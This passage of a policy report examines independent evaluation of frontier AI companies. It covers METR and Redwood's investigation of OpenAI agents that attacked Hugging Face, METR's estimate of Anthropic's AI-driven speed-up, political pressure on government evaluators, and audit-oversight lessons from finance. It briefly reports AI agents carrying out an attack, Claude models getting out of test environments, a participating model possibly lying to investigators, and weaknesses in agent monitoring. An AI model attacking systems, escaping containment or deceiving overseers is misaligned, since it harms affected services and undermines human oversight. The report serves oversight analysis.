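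The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They saw no specific instance of it lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught a lie. A second model, from a rival company, might have missed different things, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential records.

Despite these errors, the investigators thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The most important figures, such as the 700 attackers, come from automated searches followed by spot checks, so they are better read as good estimates than as exact counts.

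### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states in the report's summary that, apart from the redactions described there, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

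Besides the redactions, OpenAI influenced the text by commenting on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This worry affected decisions they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They added that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

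Both statements can be true, because a report can get every fact right and still make a company look better through the order of its points or the strength of its criticism. Readers can't measure the effect, since the earlier drafts are private. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested making such access compulsory after serious incidents.

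OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis. But METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

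### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic was slower and narrower. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. These questions matter because models that help build their successors could become dangerous faster than anyone can prepare.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index understated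 Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Individual productivity is not the same as the pace of a whole company's progress, but the gap between the 12-fold figure and the twofold figure shows why an evaluator needs more than interviews.

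Access to private documents also let METR check Anthropic's public statements. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was literally consistent with that, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

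METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say that its conclusions depended on redacted material but could not overrule the redactions. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would be commercially damaging and risk giving other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic could still show the evidence to a few more experts in confidence. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI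 in 2027*, suggests that Congress ask to see the full report, and subpoena it if necessary.

A second opinion would be useful because METR's own staff disagreed. Most of the staff on the project settled on a doubling, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, which suggests that it might have done so again with more time.

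Anthropic also limited what METR could learn. It withheld a few pieces of information as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion about that split, so outsiders still have only Anthropic's figures for how much computing power goes to safety.

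METR disclosed that one member of its team had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Much the same concern had influenced the Hugging Face report.

### The incidents at Anthropic

METR does not appear to have published its investigation of the cases in which Claude models got out of test environments at Anthropic. By early December 2026, neither its list of updates nor its front page showed a report on them. METR may have published one elsewhere, since the list leaves out some of its best-known reports, including the one on Hugging Face. Until METR publishes its findings, nobody can compare how it treats Anthropic and OpenAI after similar failures.

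### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited "the way I communicated with METR" but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

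Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said he was told that OpenAI had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and denied it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them over "safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said OpenAI had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than this, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

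The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't described a specific breach, and companies often have legal reasons not to discuss why they dismissed someone. The researchers have an interest in being believed, but they published their account under their own names and invited OpenAI to put its concerns in writing.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious. The Hugging Face investigators depended on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had compiled the data and what might be missing. Suppose METR asks for one set of logs and an engineer knows that a second exists. An engineer who feels safe will probably mention the second set, but one who has just seen METR's main contact lose their job, without learning which rule that person broke, may answer only the question asked. METR would have no way of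 knowing the answer was incomplete.

The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that communications about their dismissal had already had a chilling effect on former colleagues. No outsider has measured this effect, and doing so would be hard because people who have stopped talking are unlikely to say so. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

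### What the evaluators could and could not check

The evaluators were most useful when they could compare the evidence a company had selected with a fuller record. That is how they found that OpenAI's first transcripts covered less than a third of the activity, and that Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private figures. Neither company necessarily meant to mislead. OpenAI's staff were still investigating the attack and may not have known how much their search had missed.

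The three assessments revealed much less about whether the companies behaved responsibly. None established whether managers had ignored warnings or whether the company's repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's agent monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. To check a repair, an evaluator has to come back after the company has made it, and these agreements let the company decide whether to allow that.

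## Can government evaluators withstand political pressure?

A government evaluator with the right legal powers could insist on checking a company's repairs, but the politicians above it could tell it not to check, or not to publish what it finds.

Five protections make such interference harder. If a statute sets up the evaluator, ministers can't abolish it or change its mission without going back to the legislature. Rules on appointing and removing its head can stop a president from dismissing that person over an unwelcome finding. A budget that ministers can't quickly cut makes it harder for them to punish the evaluator by withholding money. A power to compel information lets the evaluator work without the companies' goodwill, and a right to publish stops officials from suppressing its reports.

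| Protection | CAISI (United States) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | None of its own | None of its own | The Commission created it; the AI Act gives it tasks |
| Protected head | No | No | No special protection; the Commission appoints its own officials |
| Secure budget | Congress votes the money, with no guarantee for later years | Ministers set it | Part of the Commission's budget, within a seven-year EU plan |
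| Power to compel information | No; voluntary agreements | No; voluntary agreements | Yes, through the Commission, for models on the EU market |
| Right to publish | No guaranteed right | No guaranteed right | The Commission decides |

Neither CAISI nor the UK institute has any of the five securely. CAISI is a unit of the Commerce Department, and Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make it permanent, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The UK institute is part of Britain's science and technology ministry.

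The EU AI Office has much stronger powers over companies. The EU's treaties also forbid the Commission from taking instructions from national governments. But the Office has little protection from the Commission itself, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based. The Commission may therefore have reasons unrelated to safety to go easy on those companies.

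### Three heads in a year

The British and US institutes both originally had "Safety" in their names. British ministers changed theirs to "Security" in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI that June. CAISI concentrates on measuring "demonstrable risks", according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

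A narrower mission can be sensible when experts are scarce. But the word "demonstrable" makes it possible to drop work on dangers nobody has seen yet, such as a lasting loss of control over AI agents. Neither government needed a legislative vote to make these changes.

Collin Burns left CAISI in the spring of 2026, less than a week after becoming its director. The Washington Post, cited by MeriTalk, reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a public dispute. Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, and a general rule on past employers would also have applied to people from OpenAI and Google.

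Chris Fall became director of CAISI in April and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official indicated that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, became acting director.

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give the evaluators' findings more influence over decisions,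 but it would also make the findings easier for the White House to control.

### Rules that outsiders can't read

The administration has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Semafor reported that officials briefed a handful of technology firms on it in 2026 and said they would not publish it. Other firms worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

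The White House did not explain the secrecy to Semafor. Hiding the test questions would be reasonable, but it is harder to justify hiding which models the government reviews, how long a review lasts, or what happens when a model does badly.

Companies have reason to cooperate even though the reviews are voluntary. In June 2026, the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Lutnick lifted the block and said that Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Even if that is the full account, outsiders can't tell without published criteria whether another company would have faced the same treatment for the same fault.

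The White House AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, could change these arrangements. President Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. Its charter covers AI risks and how companies report breaches and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Within days, the Force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, but the consequences of refusing are unclear.

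The Force has none of the protections in the table. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and its other leaders run parts of the same administration. One of them, Pentagon official Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum justifying the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. The Force's report will recommend what role the government should play in AI, so Anthropic's opponent in a lawsuit is helping to shape the rules for overseeing the company.

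### How Britain lost its early access

The UK institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but it relies on American companies to supply them. In September 2026, it learned that this supply could easily stop.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

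Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. American officials may have finished testing Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

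The American argument has some merit, because a government may want to know what a model can do to its own networks before it lets even an ally's agency examine the model. But the request also removed a second opinion when developers could most easily act on it. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites Politico's reporting that the companies did not object.

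The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure the change. Asked how long the access would last, he said that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

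The block lasted only a few weeks, but new frontier models now appear about every few weeks. The institute kept its budget, staff and expertise throughout, and the White House needed no court order or new law to interrupt its work. A British law entitling the institute to access would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse Washington's request, but they could still have complied and released their models later in Britain.

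### The Pentagon and Anthropic

People who distrust government oversight of AI fear that officials could use it to punish a company they dislike. The best test so far comes from military purchasing. In March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security systems.

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In late 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it considered Claude too unreliable for such weapons and thought surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

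On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced online that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs".

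The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Action by "any person" to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic's conduct fit? | No | Yes, whatever its motive |
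| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No; it acted over the contract |
| Was a hearing afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found little evidence of a real security fear. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a four-page memorandum as the government's entire rationale and notes that officials wrote it after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought officials had contradicted themselves by threatening to treat Anthropic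 as essential to national security and by continuing to negotiate with it after calling it a danger.

The government argues that armed forces must know their tools will work, and that elected leaders should decide how to use them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold a veto over it. The majority in Washington accepted that Hegseth had raised a serious danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

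The two courts' findings on whether Anthropic could interfere with the Pentagon's systems are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic cannot interfere with a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has already installed, but it trains the next version and could teach it to refuse certain tasks. The courts do disagree about motive. Lin saw retaliation, while the appeals judges saw a purchasing dispute, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety.

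The Pentagon also had the milder option of no longer buying Claude. Nobody disputed that it could do this, and Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The appeals judges said that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. But an ordinary termination would not have stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

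Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) adds that the ruling could apply to any supplier that can push out software updates. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

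The case gives companies a reason to be less candid with government evaluators, though it doesn't show that the government has misused an audit, since no evaluator took part in the designation. The appeals judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a safety evaluator would ask about the same kind of safeguard. A company might describe its safeguards less fully if it feared the answer would reach the Pentagon. A law that barred other agencies from using what evaluators learn, except in an emergency, would reduce this fear.

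### Pressure from industry and parties

Public evaluators depend on legislators for their powers and money, and the AI industry spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, at least ten times what Congress had allowed for the American institute the year before. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

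On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Legislators who write audit rules may therefore be indebted to a frontier company whichever way they vote. Nobody has shown that this money changed a public evaluator's findings. It could more easily affect whether legislators establish a body like CAISI in law.

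Companies also lobby over who should evaluate them. After the June block on Anthropic's models, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI. NDTV points out that much of the technical work Hassabis described is already CAISI's job. An industry-led body might pay better than the government and be harder for a president to control, but the companies would have more influence over it.

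Private evaluators are exposed to partisan attacks too. David Sacks criticized METR's links to Anthropic's investors after serving as Trump's first AI czar. He did not have to dispute METR's measurements to damage its standing, because many people who distrust Anthropic will also distrust an evaluator they associate with it. An administration could go further and discourage companies from hiring a particular evaluator, as it discouraged them from sharing models with Britain. The White House accord lets companies choose their auditors, so a private request might be enough.

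### Can Congress make an AI agency independent?

Until June 2026, Congress had a well-tested way to shield an agency from the president. It gave the agency several commissioners with fixed terms and let the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, worked this way. Trump fired its two Democratic members in March 2025 without accusing them of misconduct, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

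In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court of the United States ruled for Trump by six votes to three on 29 June. The majority argued that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, and that officials who enforce the law are using that power. In its view, the president can't answer for people who can defy orders and keep their jobs, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection from such dismissals by treating its work as not really executive. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the majority considered all of this executive.

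Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, but the president can now probably fire their members at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The dissent's list of agencies at risk includes the regulators of nuclear power and the securities markets. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI regulator created in 2027 would lack that history, so the same exception would be unlikely to protect its members.

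The ruling does not change CAISI's position, because its director never had this protection. It matters more for any stronger body that Congress might create. The FRONTIER Act's licensing official, for example, would work in the Commerce Department, and the president could almost certainly remove that person. The ruling does not cover state officials, so the president cannot dismiss the Illinois attorney general for enforcing that state's audit law.

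The Court left one opening, for agencies that exercise no executive power. A body that only tested models with their developers' consent and published the results might qualify. But the Court also held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's orders against private parties, which would probably include forcing a company to hand over documents. Congress may therefore have to choose between an evaluator with a protected head and one that can compel information, though courts have not yet tested this.

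Congress can still make interference slower and more visible. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation of an agency's leaders, a quorum for decisions, or a supermajority large enough that the president's party would need at least one opponent's vote. Quorum and supermajority rules could also paralyse the agency, which would be dangerous if an evaluator had to act within days of finding a serious fault. Congress could also require an evaluator to publish its results by a fixed date, so that a president who dismissed its head would still find it harder to hide the report.

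### The case for political control

The majority in *Slaughter* also made a serious argument against independent agencies in general. If the head of an AI agency wrongly blocked a model that doctors relied on, or approved a dangerous one, voters could punish a president who had the power to intervene, but they could do little about an official whom nobody could dismiss. The majority added that agencies outside the president's control often become more subservient to Congress.

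This argument is especially strong for AI, because an independent agency staffed from the field's small, like-minded community could impose its own view of acceptable risk on everyone else. The decision to delay a useful technology because it might be dangerous involves jobs, military strength and medical progress as well as technical facts, and unelected officials have no special right to make that decision.

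But voters can hold a president responsible only for what they know about. If an official can suppress a finding that a model is dangerous, the public may not learn that there was a decision to make. An agency that obeys the president also may not be obeying the law that Congress passed. In the dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor also objected that the ruling turns the president's duty to carry out the law into a licence to defy it, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

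One way to meet both concerns is to let evaluators control the findings and elected officials decide what to do about them. The UK institute already works somewhat like this. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that the institute took care not to present its first major report as policy recommendations. The division is never complete, because someone must also choose which dangers to test for, and that choice is partly political. British ministers made such a choice when they publicly announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Voters and Parliament could at least object to that decision, whereas the American review framework gives their American counterparts nothing to examine.

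## How did financial regulators try to keep auditors and examiners independent?

Finance has used both private auditors and government examiners for decades. Accounting firms audit companies' accounts for a fee, and a public overseer inspects the firms. Government examiners supervise banks and work on site at the largest ones. AI companies and legislators have borrowed from both systems. The Illinois law resembles a company audit. Anthropic compared METR's team at its offices to the permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

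### Arthur Andersen's two jobs at Enron

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years' profits by more than $500 million. It had used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts every year.

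In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the partners in Houston whose careers depended on the client. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron's work.

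Even without consulting fees, Andersen had a financial reason to keep its client, because the audit alone brought in $25 million a year. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no sign that American auditors with more income from other services were less willing to warn that a client might go out of business.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

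### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to an audit committee of directors who have no other paid role at the company. The committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor. It can still choose a lenient firm, and the money still comes from the company, but the executives who prepare the accounts can no longer dismiss the auditor themselves. The White House accord on AI has no such rule about who chooses the auditor.

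The Act also stops auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. Separate SEC rules bar auditors from going into business with their clients. A similar rule for AI would probably disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business group.

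The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews the work must both be replaced after five years, though the firm can stay for decades. Under a separate cooling-off rule, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The firm loses the client, but the employee is free to take the job, so a similar rule for AI evaluators might avoid California's law against restricting where people work. If it applied to junior staff, however, an AI company could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of its researchers.

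Before 2002, the accounting profession largely regulated itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC.

### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy. The SEC (2026) set the 2026 levy at $306.0 million, with $280.3 million from public companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers. Larger companies pay more. A company can't withhold its share over inspection findings it dislikes, and the accounting firms under inspection don't negotiate the price.

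Inspectors visit every firm with more than 100 public-company clients each year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. They pick some of the firm's audits, read the working papers on important items such as revenue, and question the auditors. The most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still be correct, as the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*.

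The audit firm sees a draft and has 30 days to respond before the PCAOB publishes the report. Criticisms of the firm's general quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives the firm a reason to fix them, and the PCAOB has the right to return and check the fixes. METR and Redwood Research had no such right after the attack on Hugging Face.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures for the six largest firms.

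| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random, so these rates probably overstate how often the firms fall short across all their audits. The rates could also change if inspectors picked audits differently, even if the auditors' work stayed the same.

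Other auditors do worse. At small firms outside the global networks, the deficiency rate was 61% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. In 2025, inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). More than 20 years after Enron, auditors still often sign opinions on too little evidence, despite detailed standards and an overseer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

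### How KPMG learned which audits would be inspected

KPMG had poor inspection results and wanted better ones, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspection official. He brought confidential documents with him and told senior colleagues which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee, passed information to Sweet and then joined KPMG too. In 2016 and early 2017, Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and was hoping for a job at KPMG, leaked later lists of planned inspections through Holder.

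KPMG obtained the 2016 list of audits to be inspected while its auditors could still complete their files. Staff reviewed the working papers for those audits to remove weaknesses before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner who had been warned of an inspection reported it. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed those involved. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle an SEC case that also covered cheating by its staff on training exams.

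Sarbanes-Oxley's cooling-off rule did not prevent any of this, because it covers moves from an audit firm to its client, not from the auditors' regulator to an audit firm. The list was valuable because inspectors examined only a sample of audits. The equivalent of the list in AI is an evaluator's private test questions, which a company could train its models on.

### Do inspections and rotation improve audits?

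Some governments used to bar PCAOB inspectors from visiting accounting firms that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses these refusals to compare foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect more often warned that clients might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

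Investors also seem to have trusted a company's figures more once the PCAOB had begun inspecting its auditor. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began.

The evidence on rotation is weaker. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon read the files. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used confidential PCAOB data, found little benefit from a new partner in the United States, and no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed.

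Requiring companies to replace their whole audit firm can do harm. Italy has long required companies to change auditors after nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that reported profits were less reliable in a new firm's first three years than later. Compulsory replacement would probably do even more harm in AI, where few other evaluators could take METR's place, and changing only the person in charge would be less harmful.

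### Who protects the PCAOB?

The levy protects the PCAOB from the firms it inspects but not from the SEC, which appoints its board and approves its budget every year. In 2010 the Supreme Court also ruled that the SEC must be able to dismiss board members at will.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. Canadian Accountant reported that the board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC later replaced all but one of the other members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY before retiring in 2019, according to the SEC (2026). Sarbanes-Oxley allows such an appointment if the chair has not practised as an accountant for five years.

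The PCAOB's budget fell from the $399.7 million that the SEC approved for 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. The PCAOB has approved $350 million for 2027, but the SEC must still agree (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is 12% less than in 2025. Canadian Accountant reported that staff would fall by about 5%, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* reported pay cuts for board members and the highest-paid employees. Atkins defends the savings by arguing that the levy works like a tax on public companies, so its benefits to investors must justify it. The cuts are milder than those at the SEC, which had lost 15% of its staff, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* (2025).

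A change in what the PCAOB inspects may matter more than the money. The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) would focus inspections on each firm's system of quality control. Logothetis argues this will show whether a firm can produce good audits consistently. But advisers who represent investors fear inspectors will read fewer audit files and publish findings less often, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB set to consider draft strategic plan as stakeholders push competing priorities*. George Botic, the only member the SEC kept, has urged caution for the same reason. An AI auditor has a similar choice between reading a company's safety procedures and testing whether they work.

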